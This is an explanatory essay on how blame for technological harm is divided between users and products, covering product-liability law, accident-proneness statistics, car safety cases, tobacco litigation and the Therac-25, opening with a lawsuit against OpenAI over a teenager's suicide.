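# Blaming the user or blaming the product: how responsibility for technological harm has been assigned, from gambling machines to chatbots

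## Two ways to explain a harm, and the law each one leads to

People harmed while using a technology often disagree with the company that sold it about the cause. The user-pathology explanation attributes the harm to the user's illness, character or misuse, for example that the driver was reckless, the gambler was compulsive or the nurse misread the dial. The system-fault explanation attributes it to the product's design, its warnings or the organisation behind it. The explanation that prevails affects who pays for the injury, what the company must disclose and whether the product changes.

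The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide, sued OpenAI in August 2025. They alleged that its chatbot, ChatGPT, was a defective product and that OpenAI had failed to warn parents of known dangers. In November, OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had not caused his death and cited risk factors that went back years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). In the filing, quoted by TechSpot, OpenAI attributed the harm "in whole or in part" to his misuse of ChatGPT.

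### The person and the system

In *Human error* (2000), the psychologist James Reason drew a similar distinction for mistakes in hospitals. Under what he called the person approach, investigators trace the unsafe acts of nurses, surgeons and other front-line staff to forgetfulness, inattention, carelessness or recklessness. Managers then respond with posters, extra procedures, retraining or discipline. Under the system approach, investigators expect people to make errors even in the best organisations, and ask how and why the defences against those errors failed.

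Reason compared these defences to slices of Swiss cheese. A hospital or power station has many layers of protection, such as alarms, automatic shutdowns, trained staff and written procedures, and each layer has holes that open, close and move. An accident usually happens only when holes in many layers briefly line up. Some holes come from "active failures", the slips and violations of people in direct contact with the system. Others come from "latent conditions", decisions by designers, builders and managers that may lie dormant for years. At Chernobyl the operators broke plant procedures and switched off safety systems, and an investigator who took the person approach could stop there. Reason argued that such acts nearly always have causes higher up in the organisation, and that nearly all adverse events combine active failures with latent conditions.

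Reason argued that the person approach lasts because blaming an individual is emotionally more satisfying than blaming an institution, suits managers, and was legally more convenient, at least in Britain. But it does little to prevent the next accident, because the same circumstances tend to provoke the same errors in different people. In aviation maintenance, which Reason thought was close to medical practice, investigators judged about 90% of quality lapses blameless. The term "use error" in medical-device safety reflects the same thinking, since it describes a user's mistake without assigning blame.

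Reason's argument applies less well to consumer products than to hospitals. His subjects were trained staff whose employers wanted them to avoid the error. A gambler or smoker has no training and chose the product, and the company may earn money from the use that does the damage. But his observation about recurrence still applies. If many different users are harmed in the same way in the same circumstances, the circumstances are probably part of the cause.

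News coverage may influence which explanation the public prefers. In *Is Anyone Responsible?* (1991), the political scientist Shanto Iyengar compared "episodic" television news, which depicts a particular event or person, with "thematic" news, which presents general evidence about a problem. He gave people in Suffolk County, New York, questionnaires before and after they watched videotapes about poverty, racial inequality, crime or terrorism (experiments he had described in *How Citizens Think about National Issues*, 1989). In the poverty experiments, episodic stories showed a person or family in economic hardship, while Iyengar edited the thematic stories so that no poor individual appeared. Viewers of the episodic stories were more likely to hold the poor responsible for their poverty, while viewers of the thematic stories more often named failed government programmes or economic conditions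 (summarised in Springer and Harwood, 2023).

Later work makes this finding look less general. Ostfeld and Mutz (2014), in *Revisiting the Effects of Case Reports in the News*, note that Iyengar used real broadcasts, so his episodic and thematic stories differed in much more than the presence of an individual, and that his results varied a good deal from issue to issue. They ran a survey experiment on immigration policy with a national sample of white Americans. A story about an identified victim raised support for policies that would help such victims only when the victim closely resembled the respondent, and it lowered support when the victim was dissimilar. Boukes (2022), in *Episodic and Thematic Framing Effects on the Attribution of Responsibility*, followed 3,270 people in the Netherlands during the economic crisis of 2009 to 2015 and found that episodic news lowered the blame they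 placed on individual citizens, the reverse of Iyengar's result. A news story about one injured user could therefore push readers towards either explanation, depending largely, if Ostfeld and Mutz are right, on whether readers see the user as someone like themselves.

### Negligence and strict liability

An injured user who wants compensation has to turn the system-fault explanation into a legal claim. The older claim is negligence. The user must show that the company owed a duty of reasonable care, that it failed to meet that duty, and that the failure caused actual harm. The jury therefore examines the company's conduct, asking what it knew, what it did, and what a careful company would have done. Much of the evidence is in the company's own files, which makes negligence expensive to prove.

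Strict liability removes the need to prove carelessness. California's highest court applied it to defective products in 1963, in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, after a power tool injured its user, and most American states followed. In *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978), the same court said the rule was meant to make manufacturers bear the cost of defective products, rather than injured people "powerless to protect themselves". It also stressed that a manufacturer does not insure everyone who uses its product. The plaintiff must still prove that a defect caused the injury, and the manufacturer is not liable for uses that nobody could have foreseen.

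The easiest defect to recognise is a manufacturing defect, where one item departs from the maker's plan. In *Cronin v. J. B. E. Olson Corp.*, a California case of 1972, a metal catch in a bread van broke in a collision because the metal was porous, and the sliding trays pushed the driver through the windscreen. A design defect is harder to establish. Every item matches the maker's plan, but the plaintiff argues that the product is unreasonably dangerous anyway. Courts had no flawless item to compare it with, so they needed another standard.

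### Two tests for a defective design

California's standard comes from the California Supreme Court's *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co* (1978), and the facts of the case illustrate the dispute between the two explanations. In August 1970 Ray Barker was operating a high-lift loader on a building site, with only limited instruction, because the regular operator had not come to work. The ground sloped sharply in several directions. As he raised a load of lumber, his co-workers thought they saw the load tip and shouted to him to jump. He jumped, and a falling piece of lumber struck him.

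Barker's experts blamed the loader. It had a narrow base, no roll bar or seat belts, and no outriggers, the mechanical arms that steady a machine on uneven ground. An operator could also easily knock the levelling lever by accident. The defendants' experts blamed Barker's inexperience and said he had misused the loader on unsuitable terrain. The trial judge told the jurors that they could find a design defect only if the loader was unreasonably dangerous "for its intended use", and they decided for the defendants by ten votes to two.

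The California Supreme Court reversed that judgment and set out two ways to prove a design defect. Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than ordinary consumers would expect when they use it as intended or in some other reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, which lawyers elsewhere usually call risk-utility, a design is defective if its benefits do not outweigh its dangers. Jurors applying this test consider how severe and likely the danger is, whether a safer design was feasible, and what its cost and drawbacks would have been.

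A plaintiff can win under either test. The risk-benefit test also helps plaintiffs in California because once they show that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks, according to the law firm Horvitz & Levy. Many other states leave that burden on the plaintiff and require proof of a reasonable alternative design.

The consumer-expectation test is easiest to apply to familiar products and becomes contentious when ordinary users have only a vague idea of how a product works. In *McCabe v. American Honda Motor Co* (2002), a driver testified that she had bought a car with an air bag for safety and expected the bag to inflate in a high-speed head-on collision. Honda's expert said the air bag had performed as designed, and the parties disputed whether the test suited air bags at all.

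### Warnings, misuse and known dangers

A company can also be liable for failing to warn users of a risk it knew or should have known about. In a failure-to-warn claim, the dates of internal studies and complaints matter a great deal, because a company has no duty to disclose a risk that nobody could have discovered when it sold the product. The plaintiff must also show that a proper warning would have made a difference. The company may answer that the user already knew of the danger or would have ignored the warning.

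Misuse is the most direct legal form of the user-pathology explanation, but it has limits as a defence. Foreseeable misuse is use against instructions that the maker should have expected and designed for. People stand on chairs, so a chair maker has reason to make the seat strong enough even if it prints "do not stand" on the label. The words "reasonably foreseeable" in the *Barker* test extend a maker's responsibility beyond the uses in its manual. A ban in a company's terms of use therefore does not settle whether the company is responsible, and a plaintiff may even offer the ban as evidence that the company foresaw the misuse.

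In a different defence, assumption of risk, the company argues that the user knew of a specific danger and chose to face it. For a long time, this defence defeated a product claim completely if it succeeded. But it did not cover every obvious hazard. In *Luque v. McLean* (1972), California's highest court held that a jury could find a power mower with an unguarded hole defective even though anyone could see the hole. The judges in *Daly* noted that, perversely, a manufacturer could gain from the complete defence by making a product so plainly defective that the user must have noticed.

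### Proof of cause

All of these claims require proof that the defect, the missing warning or the careless conduct contributed to the harm. If a catch in a van breaks, an engineer can often trace the sequence of events. Illnesses and mental-health crises have many possible causes, so lawyers separate general causation, which means that the product can cause this kind of harm, from specific causation, which means that it did so in this person.

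Evidence of general causation comes largely from studies of groups, which can also provide evidence about individuals. Suppose 3 in 10,000 users of a product develop an illness, against 1 in 10,000 comparable non-users. The relative risk, R, is 3, and two of every three cases among users would not have occurred without the product. In general, that share is (R − 1)/R, which exceeds one half when R exceeds 2. A civil plaintiff needs to show only that a claim is more likely true than not, so some American courts have looked for a doubling of risk when the case for specific causation rests on group data.

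The formula gives an average and assumes that users and non-users do not differ in other ways that affect the illness. A user who was ill before buying the product had a higher risk from the start, so the average may be inaccurate for that person. A defendant therefore has good reason to ask for medical records.

A defendant takes a vulnerable victim as found, so an earlier illness does not excuse a defendant whose wrong made matters worse. In *Vosburg v. Putney* (Wisconsin Supreme Court, 1891), a schoolboy lightly kicked a classmate on the shin. The leg had an earlier injury, and the classmate lost the use of it. The boy was liable for the whole loss, although he could not have foreseen it. The rule concerns the extent of the damages once the plaintiff has proved a wrong, and it does not make a product defective. A food that harms one person with a very rare allergy may be a sound product,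 though its maker may have to print a warning about an allergy that a substantial number of people share. If the illness would have led to the same harm anyway, the defendant can ask to pay only for the harm that its wrong added or hastened.

Courts long applied a harsher rule to suicide. In *Scheffer v. Railroad Company* (1881), a passenger was injured in a railway collision and died by suicide eight months later. The US Supreme Court held that his own act, not the railway's negligence, was the "proximate cause" of his death, meaning the cause close enough to the harm to carry liability. In such cases, lawyers say the suicide breaks the causal chain. Under this rule, a judge could reject a claim however careless the defendant had been.

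Courts have since allowed exceptions. A claim may proceed if the defendant's wrong caused a mental illness or an impulse the person could not resist, or if the defendant deliberately inflicted severe distress. Hospitals and jails may also be liable, because they have a duty to protect people in their care whom they know to be at risk. Some courts go further and treat suicide like any other harm, asking whether it was a foreseeable result of what the defendant did.

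### Dividing the loss

Under contributory negligence, the older rule, a plaintiff whose own carelessness contributed to the harm in any degree recovered nothing, so courts had to choose between the two explanations. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co.* (1975), the California Supreme Court replaced this rule with pure comparative fault, under which the jury assigns percentages of responsibility and the judge reduces the award by the plaintiff's share. Many other states allow a reduced award only if the plaintiff's share is below 50% or, in some of them, no more than 50%.

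*Li* concerned negligence. *Daly* was about whether a jury could also reduce an award under strict liability, where nobody has to prove the company was careless. Kirk Daly, a 36-year-old lawyer, hit a metal divider fence on a Los Angeles freeway in 1970. His car door opened, and he was thrown out and killed. His family blamed an exposed push-button on the door latch. General Motors and the other defendants introduced evidence that he was drunk, had not fastened his seat belt and had not locked the door, and the jury decided in their favor. The California Supreme Court reversed the judgment because the trial court had admitted that evidence, but it also held that comparative fault applies to strict liability.

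Opponents had argued that nobody can compare a defective latch with a careless driver. The judges partly agreed, and suggested "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" as a better name for what juries do. Opponents also feared that smaller awards would weaken a manufacturer's incentive to make safe products. The judges replied that a manufacturer remains liable for its share and cannot count on the next victim being at fault. This second point is persuasive for door latches, but weaker for products that mostly harm people juries tend to blame, such as heavy gamblers.

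The award depends heavily on the rule. Suppose a user loses $10 million and a jury finds the user 30% at fault. Under pure comparative fault, the award is $10 million × (1 − 0.30), or $7 million. The table also includes a user who is 60% at fault, because the 50% bar doesn't change the award for a user who is 30% at fault.

| Rule or finding | User 30% at fault | User 60% at fault |
|---|---|---|
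| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 |
| Pure comparative fault | $7 million | $4 million |
| Comparative fault with a 50% bar | $7 million | $0 |
| No defect, and no other successful claim | $0 | $0 |

The contributory-negligence row describes a negligence suit. In a strict-liability suit in California before *Daly*, a user's ordinary carelessness usually did not reduce the award, so the user who was 30% at fault could have collected the full $10 million. A user who had knowingly accepted the danger would have collected nothing. The judges in *Daly* decided to reduce the award by the user's percentage of fault in both cases, which helped some plaintiffs and hurt others.

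The last row explains much of how companies defend themselves. Evidence about the user's conduct saves the company $3 million if it persuades the jury to assign the user 30% of the responsibility, and $10 million if it persuades the jury that the product had no defect or that the user's illness was the only cause.

### Different questions about the same event

Both explanations can be true of one injury. A driver can be drunk and a door latch badly designed, and the judges in *Daly* wrote that one party's conduct and another's product may together produce the harm. Much of the apparent conflict arises because judges, doctors and designers have different questions to answer. A court has to decide whether a defect contributed to this person's injury, and who should pay how much. A doctor wants to know what condition the patient has and which treatment will help. A correct diagnosis of addiction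 or psychosis can leave open whether a product set off the crisis or made it worse.

Designers may move a lever or add a warning to protect future users, even if everyone hurt so far was careless, without admitting that the old design was defective. In U.S. federal courts, Rule 407 of the Federal Rules of Evidence generally bars plaintiffs from using a safety improvement made after an injury to prove that the earlier product was defective, partly so that companies do not delay repairs for fear of losing a lawsuit.

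## Workers, drivers and smokers, 1910s to 1990s

### Accident proneness

British researchers gave the user-pathology explanation a statistical form during the First World War. Major Greenwood (Major was his first name) was a medical statistician in the health and welfare section of the Ministry of Munitions. He met Hilda Woods there in 1916 and sent her to inspect factories' sickness records, according to *Major Greenwood (1880–1949)*. In 1919 they published a report on how many accidents individual munitions workers had. Psychologists still summarise the result as showing that a small percentage of workers had most of the accidents, as *Measuring Failures Proneness* does. Greenwood and Woods attributed the pattern mainly to differences between the workers, and in the 1920s psychologists named the supposed trait "accident proneness". The idea suggested a simple remedy of identifying the few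 accident-prone workers and moving them to other work.

But a few people will have many of the accidents even if everyone is equally careful. Suppose 100 workers have 50 accidents in a year, and each accident is equally likely to happen to any of them. Under the Poisson distribution, about 61 workers would have no accident, 30 would have one, and 9 would have two or more. Those 9 would have about 20 of the 50 accidents, or 40%. A manager who replaced all 9 could expect no improvement the following year, because the replacements would face the same risk.

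Unequal exposure concentrates accidents further. Suppose 50 of the workers operate lathes and average 0.9 accidents a year, while the other 50 work in the stores and average 0.1. The total is still 50, but now about 12 workers have two or more accidents, and those 12 have about 27 of the 50. Nearly all of the 12 work at lathes, and this pattern would be expected even if none of them were clumsy.

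Greenwood and another statistician, George Udny Yule, published accident figures in 1920 for 647 women who made high-explosive shells. The women had about 300 accidents over five weeks. The last column below shows the Poisson formula applied to the same total.

| Accidents per woman | Women observed | Women expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 447 | 406 |
| 1 | 132 | 189 |
| 2 | 42 | 44 |
| 3 | 21 | 7 |
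| 4 or more | 5 | 1 |

The 68 women with two or more accidents had 56% of the total. By chance alone, 52 women would have had two or more, accounting for 37% of the total. Much of the concentration was therefore due to chance, but not all of it, and Greenwood and Yule fit the data much better by assuming that each woman had her own level of risk. Their calculation could not show whether a higher risk came from the woman's temperament or from her machine. In 1951 the statisticians A. G. Arbous and J. E. Kerrich added that the same pattern can appear if everyone starts with an equal risk and one accident makes another more likely, for example by leaving the worker hurt or nervous.

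Researchers also had evidence about working conditions. *The Causes of Industrial Accidents* (1919) reported that accidents were nearly three and a half times as frequent on a twelve-hour day as on a ten-hour day. Yet H. M. Vernon's inquiry for the Health of Munition Workers Committee excluded defective machinery and missing guards on the grounds that they were obvious causes, according to *Industrial Accidents in War-Time* (1918). In 1931 Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, attributed 88% of industrial accidents to workers' unsafe acts. He relied heavily on reports by supervisors, who had their own reasons to blame the workers.

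Compensation laws shifted much of the cost of injuries to employers without settling who was to blame. Under Britain's act of 1897, and the state laws that Americans passed from about 1911, an injured worker could usually collect a limited sum without proving that the employer was careless. The idea that accidents came from flaws in the worker remained influential in prevention. In 1964 Britain's Chief Inspector of Factories, R. K. Christy, wrote that legislation could require dangerous machines to be fenced but was mostly unsuited to controlling errors of human behaviour. *Accidents and Apathy*, a history of British safety regulation, quotes his remarks. A 2007 review by Ellen Visser and colleagues found more people with repeated accidents than chance would produce, though greater exposure to danger could explain this.

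### From the driver to the car

American road-safety campaigns before the 1960s focused mostly on drivers. Police forces, car makers and the National Safety Council urged people to slow down, stay sober and obey the signs, and some psychologists hoped to find accident-prone drivers and keep them off the road. Drivers did cause many crashes, but the campaigns did little to explain why one person survived a collision and another died in a similar one.

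In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), the lawyer Ralph Nader argued that car companies knew how to protect people in a crash but had chosen to spend money on styling instead. He wrote about the "second collision", in which the occupant hits the inside of the car. His first chapter accused General Motors of selling a small car, the Corvair, with a rear suspension that could make drivers lose control. General Motors hired private detectives to investigate him, and in March 1966 its president apologised at a Senate hearing. The scandal brought Nader's argument far more attention, and in September Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which gave the federal government power to set safety standards for new cars. Nader's case against the Corvair was weaker. In 1972 the federal safety agency reported that the early models were no more likely than comparable cars to go out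 of control or roll over.

William Haddon, the physician who first headed that agency, had a method for finding causes that people looking for someone to blame would miss. He divided a crash into three phases and, for each, listed factors in the person, the vehicle and the surroundings. This grid is known as the Haddon matrix. The entries here are examples.

| Phase | Person | Vehicle | Surroundings |
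|---|---|---|---|
| Before the crash | Driver is drunk | Brakes are worn | Bend is too sharp |
| During the crash | Passenger has no seat belt on | Steering column is rigid | Pole stands close to the road |
| After the crash | Victim is old and frail | Fuel tank leaks | Ambulance is far away |

The campaigns had concentrated on the top left cell. Haddon argued that the best place to intervene might be elsewhere, even when the driver is plainly at fault. Collapsible steering columns, for example, protect both a drunk driver and the sober driver he hits.

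Courts had to decide whether car manufacturers had any duty to protect people in a crash. Roy Evans was driving a 1961 Chevrolet station wagon across an intersection when another car hit it from the left. The side collapsed and killed him. His widow argued that General Motors should have used a frame with side rails instead of an X-shaped one, and her lawyers produced a General Motors advertisement that praised the side rails on its 1959 Oldsmobile. In *Evans v. General Motors Corporation* (1966), Judge Knoch held that she had no case. He wrote that the intended purpose of a car did not include collisions, even if the manufacturer could foresee them. He reasoned that General Motors also knew people sometimes drove cars into water, but it had no duty to fit them with pontoons. Judge Kiley dissented because he thought the company owed buyers reasonable protection in accidents that it could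 expect and that a careful driver could not avoid.

Another federal appeals court came close to Kiley's view two years later. Erling Larsen had been driving a 1963 Corvair when a head-on collision drove the steering shaft back into his head. The shaft was a solid piece that began 2.7 inches ahead of the front tyres. Larsen claimed that the shaft had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the collision. In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), Judge Gibson ruled that Larsen could take this claim to trial. Gibson cited estimates, including one from an article Haddon had co-written, that between a quarter and two-thirds of all cars are at some time involved in an accident that kills or injures someone. He reasoned that because collisions were "statistically inevitable", whether or not the driver was at fault, a manufacturer had to use reasonable care to limit the harm they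 did.

Under this duty, General Motors would owe damages only for the harm its design added. If a driver would have suffered $100,000 of injuries in a well-designed car and suffered $400,000 in the actual one, the manufacturer's share would be $300,000. In *Dreisonstok v. Volkswagenwerk* (1974), another appeals court stressed that the test was unreasonable risk. It reasoned that drivers have found almost every conceivable way to wreck a car, so a test of foreseeability alone would require a crash-proof one. Courts remained divided until 1977, when the court that had decided *Evans* abandoned that ruling.

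The blame shifted in this case because accident statistics let Gibson treat a crash as part of the ordinary use of a car. Nobody had to show that drivers were more careful than the safety campaigns had assumed. General Motors argued that safety standards should come from the 1966 act, but Gibson pointed to a clause in the act under which a company that complied with a federal standard could still be liable under the common law.

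### Sudden acceleration in the Audi 5000

In the 1980s many Americans blamed the Audi 5000 for accidents that investigators later attributed mostly to drivers. Owners reported that the car had shot forwards or backwards, usually just after they shifted out of "Park", and that the brakes had not stopped it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the successor to Haddon's agency, counted 556 complaints per 100,000 cars, compared with 28 for all makes, according to the National Academies' *The Safety Promise and Challenge of Automotive Electronics*. In November 1986 the CBS programme *60 Minutes* broadcast "Out of Control", a report on the car. Audi's American sales fell from about 74,000 in 1985 to about 12,000 in 1991.

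NHTSA asked a government research centre to examine the Audi and then a wider group of cars. For *An Examination of Sudden Acceleration*, Pollard and Sussman (1989) studied ten models with the help of outside experts. They tested engines, brakes and cruise controls, exposed electronic parts to heat, cold and radio interference, and interviewed drivers. Their main argument was that if a driver was pressing the brake, the throttle and brakes would have had to fail at the same moment, and the brakes then recover without leaving a trace. Investigators had found physical evidence of brake failure in only a handful of thousands of reported cases. Pollard and Sussman concluded that in the vast majority of cases with no evident malfunction, the driver had most probably pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, or both pedals together.

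They did not think the drivers were lying. A person in a sudden emergency may remember the movement they intended rather than the one they made. If the brake and accelerator feel similar, the driver cannot feel the mistake and presses harder as the car speeds up.

Audi owners complained about 20 times as often as the average, partly because of publicity, since complaints peaked when television networks discussed the problem. The cars' design also contributed. Every car with a high complaint rate whose pedals the researchers measured had them close together or nearly level, which made it easier to press the wrong one. Many Audi buyers were used to large American cars with widely spaced pedals, and complaints fell steeply as owners drove more miles. Some Audis also had a faulty idle stabiliser, a device that controls engine speed when the driver's foot is off the accelerator. The fault could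 make the car surge for less than two seconds, too gently to explain the crashes but enough to startle a driver into pressing the wrong pedal. In three experiments, researchers made a car surge without warning, and 4 of 331 drivers hit the accelerator by mistake.

Audi fitted many of the cars with a shift-lock, which keeps the car in "Park" until the driver presses the brake. Over about two years, complaint rates were roughly 60% lower for cars with the lock than for those without it. Pollard and Sussman took this as support for pedal error. The evidence is somewhat weaker than it looks, because a driver whose foot is already on the brake can also more easily control a real surge. But the difference shows that changing the product can prevent many accidents even when the driver's mistake is the immediate cause.

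Two decades later, the National Academies committee reviewed the investigation and endorsed NHTSA's reasons for blaming pedal error. It added that investigators who find pedal error should still ask what in the vehicle contributed to it. Some critics still reject the pedal-error finding altogether, including Belt (2025), who disputes the conclusion about the Audi in *NHTSA's 1989 Pollard and Sussman Report Concluding Pedal Confusion is the Cause*.

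### Toyota's pedals, mats and software

The same dispute returned with Toyota in the 2000s. Between 2003 and 2006, NHTSA closed four inquiries prompted by owners' petitions, and each time it thought the driver had probably pressed the wrong pedal. In 2007 its analysts noticed different complaints, in which cars already travelling fast kept accelerating for a long time. They found that loose rubber floor mats could slide forward and trap the accelerator, and Toyota recalled the mats. In August 2009 a Lexus with a mat made for a different model crashed near San Diego and killed four people, one of whom had called the emergency services to say the accelerator was stuck. KPBS (2010) reported that the story changed overnight after that call, and "cars, not people, were to blame".

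Toyota eventually recalled nearly 8 million vehicles in the United States for trapped pedals and sticking pedals, according to a government statement quoted in IEEE Spectrum's *NASA Can't Find Unintended Acceleration Causes in Toyota's Electronic Throttle Control System*. Some owners suspected a third cause, the electronic system that had replaced the cable between the pedal and the engine. Over a decade, NHTSA had received about 3,000 reports of sudden acceleration in Toyotas, including allegations of 93 deaths, five of which it had confirmed, according to the Associated Press's *Government finds no electronic flaws in Toyotas* (2011). NHTSA asked NASA engineers to examine the electronics.

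The NASA team found two ways the system could, in theory, open the throttle wide without its safety checks catching it. One was a software failure that the second, supervising processor missed. The other was a pair of electrical faults in the pedal sensors that together looked like a normal signal from the driver's foot. If pairs of faults were causing accidents, single faults should have been much more common, but Toyota's warranty records showed too few of them. The team also found no software error that would explain the complaints. But it warned that no practical amount of testing can prove software free of faults, and that the way Toyota had organised the code made automated checking impossible in places.

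Crash recorders provided evidence that the Audi investigators had lacked. NHTSA examined 58 Camry crashes in which someone had reported or suspected unintended acceleration. It set aside 6 for lack of usable data and 12 that turned out not to involve unintended acceleration. Of the remaining 40, it attributed one to a floor mat that had trapped the pedal and 39 to pedal error. In 29 of those 39 the recorder showed no braking, and in 6 more the driver braked only in the last second or at impact. This is strong evidence about low-speed crashes in car parks and driveways, where most of the 39 began, but weaker evidence about rare failures at higher speeds. It also depends on the recorders being accurate.

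In October 2013, however, an Oklahoma jury found Toyota liable for a 2007 crash. Jean Bookout, who was 76, had lost control of a 2005 Camry on a motorway exit. She was badly hurt and her passenger, Barbara Schwarz, died. The software expert Michael Barr, who had studied Toyota's source code, testified that several faults in the throttle software could have made the car accelerate. The jury, which needed at least nine of its twelve members to agree, awarded $3 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Toyota settles acceleration lawsuit after $3-million verdict* (2013). Toyota settled within hours, before the jury could decide on punitive damages. It had won three earlier jury trials, but none of those juries had heard Barr's theory.

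NASA had assessed the complaints about Toyotas in general, while the jurors had to decide the cause of one crash and could weigh its details. Bookout had pulled the parking brake and left a skid mark about 100 feet long, according to Safety Research & Strategies' *Toyota Electronics = Guilty In Bookout*. The mark is good evidence that she was trying to stop, though it does not show which pedal her foot was on. Barr's testimony established a possible mechanism, but nobody has shown that it accounts for a large share of the complaints, and the verdict is not a reason to discard the recorder data.

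Toyota's largest penalty concerned floor mats and sticking pedals, not software. In 2014 the company admitted that it had misled the public about them, and it agreed to pay $1.2 billion and accept an independent monitor, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Justice Department Announces Criminal Charge Against Toyota Motor Corporation*. Its own tests in 2007 had shown that the design of several models made a trapped pedal more likely, but it had not told NHTSA. In autumn 2009, while it was assuring customers that it had dealt with the "root cause", it cancelled a planned change to the sticking pedals and told staff to put nothing about the cancellation in writing. A manager's presentation that September had listed mats, sticking pedals and drivers who pressed both pedals at once as confirmed causes of unwanted acceleration in North America. Toyota therefore had good grounds for blaming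 some drivers, but it was just as confident when it reassured others whose cars were defective.

### Cigarettes and the freedom to choose

The cigarette companies had a simpler defence, because smokers bought and lit the product on purpose. Their lawyers argued that smoking was an adult's free choice and that everybody knew the risks. At the same time, the companies denied that anyone had proved smoking caused cancer. The two positions are hard to reconcile, but the company won whether a jury doubted the science or blamed the smoker. By the early 1990s, after four decades of lawsuits, the industry had not paid damages to a single smoker.

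Rose Cipollone of New Jersey began smoking in 1942, when she was 16, and died of lung cancer in 1984, the year after she and her husband Antonio sued three cigarette companies. Their lawyers obtained internal company documents and showed some to the jury. In June 1988 the jurors rejected the claims of fraud and conspiracy but found that one company, Liggett, had failed to warn smokers adequately before 1966, when warnings first appeared on packets. They also found that Cipollone had voluntarily and unreasonably faced a known danger, and they assigned her 80% of the responsibility and Liggett 20%.

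Under New Jersey's version of comparative fault, a plaintiff who was more than half to blame received nothing, so the finding that she was 80% to blame defeated her estate's claim completely. Accounts of the case sometimes wrongly imply that the family received 20% of a larger award. The jury awarded $400,000 to her husband on a separate claim, breach of express warranty, because Liggett's advertisements had made promises about the safety of its cigarettes. An appeals court overturned that award in 1990 and ordered a new trial.

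The US Supreme Court heard the case in 1992 and held that the federal labelling law of 1969 blocked claims that the companies should have put further warnings in their later advertising. Claims of deliberate fraud and broken promises could continue. The warning label now protected the companies from some lawsuits, whereas the car safety act of 1966 had expressly preserved lawsuits. The Cipollone family dropped the case later that year, and Liggett never paid the $400,000.

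Two developments then weakened the defence of free choice. The first was the release of documents about nicotine. In 1994 someone sent thousands of pages from the cigarette company Brown & Williamson to Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, and newspapers reported on similar papers. In a 1963 memo, the company's chief lawyer had written that it was "in the business of selling nicotine, an addictive drug". In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The documents showed that a company had privately known why giving up was hard while publicly describing smoking as a matter of taste and habit. They did not show that smokers had no choice, and millions had given up.

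The tobacco companies also faced a new kind of plaintiff. In May 1994 Mississippi sued them for the cost of treating smokers under Medicaid, the public health programme for people on low incomes, and other states followed. Because the plaintiff was a state rather than a smoker, the companies could not tell a jury that it had chosen the risk, and its claim did not depend on any one patient's history. Mississippi, Florida, Texas and Minnesota settled separately for a total of about $40 billion over 25 years.

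The remaining 46 states signed the Master Settlement Agreement with the four largest companies in November 1998. The companies agreed to pay about $206 billion over the first 25 years, to stop using billboards and cartoon characters, and to close the research council and lobbying group through which they had disputed the science. They admitted no liability. They raised prices by about 45 cents a packet almost at once, so smokers paid for much of the settlement.

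The agreement required the companies to post on public websites the documents they had produced in the lawsuits. The University of California, San Francisco, used them to build an archive that now holds more than 14 million documents. Individual smokers kept the right to sue, and some began to win. In 1996 a Florida jury that had seen Brown & Williamson's papers awarded $750,000 to Grady Carter, a smoker with lung cancer, and the state's highest court upheld the award in 2000. Carter had smoked for more than 40 years, most of them after the government's first warnings. In 2006 a federal judge, Gladys Kessler, drew heavily on the industry's documents when she ruled that the companies had deceived the public for decades about the dangers of smoking and the addictiveness of nicotine.

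## Medical devices: from operator error to use error, 1985 to today

Drivers and smokers use the products that harm them, but in a hospital, a technician or nurse usually operates the device that harms a patient. Investigators can therefore blame the staff as well as the manufacturer. They can also blame the disease, because patients are already ill and a burn or a death may look like part of the illness.

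### Six overdoses from the Therac-25

In late 1982 the state-owned company Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) brought out a computer-controlled radiotherapy machine called the Therac-25. Hospitals in the United States and Canada installed eleven of them, and between June 1985 and January 1987 the machines gave six patients massive overdoses. Leveson and Turner reconstructed the events from court testimony, letters and regulators' files in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (1993).

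The machine could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. It needed a beam about 100 times as strong to make X-rays, which struck a metal target and then passed through a cone-shaped filter that absorbed much of the radiation. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. The danger was that the machine would fire the strong beam while the target and filter were out of the way.

On an earlier model, the Therac-20, separate circuits and mechanical interlocks guarded against this. AECL did not duplicate all of them on the Therac-25 and relied largely on software written by a single programmer. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL left out programming errors and put the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at 4 in a billion, without justifying the figure.

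In March 1986 an operator in Tyler, Texas, typed "x" for X-ray when she meant "e" for electron, a common slip. Within 8 seconds she moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed the return key through the remaining fields. The screen showed that the beam was ready. But the machine took about 8 seconds to set its magnets, and a programming mistake made it check for corrections only at the start of that time. One part of the program therefore kept the beam settings for X-rays, while another part read her correction and moved the turntable to the electron position. The software did not check whether the two agreed. Programmers call this a race condition, because the outcome depends on the timing of processes that run at once.

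The console then displayed "Malfunction 54" and a dose of 6 units, although the operator had requested 202. The manual did not explain the code. An AECL technician later testified that it meant the dose was either too high or too low. The reading was false because the radiation had overwhelmed the sensors. The machine treated the fault as minor, so the operator could resume treatment with a single key, and she did. She could not see or hear the patient because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. He was getting up to look for help when the beam hit him again. Later simulations suggested a dose of 16,500 to 25,000 rads, compared with the 180 his doctors had prescribed. He died five months later.

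The operator had mistyped the prescription and overridden an error message, so an investigator could easily have blamed the operator. But the machine stopped so often that staff had learned to carry on. A therapist at another clinic reported about 40 dose-rate faults on some days, and one operator testified that her instructors had told her of "so many safety mechanisms" that she thought an overdose was virtually impossible.

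Leveson and Turner describe the strongest evidence that the design mattered more than the operator's typing. Frank Borger, a physicist at the University of Chicago, noticed that his Therac-20 blew fuses whenever a new class of students began using it. He found that the students' unusual ways of editing prescriptions triggered the same software error. The Therac-20's protective circuits kept the beam off, so the error was only a nuisance.

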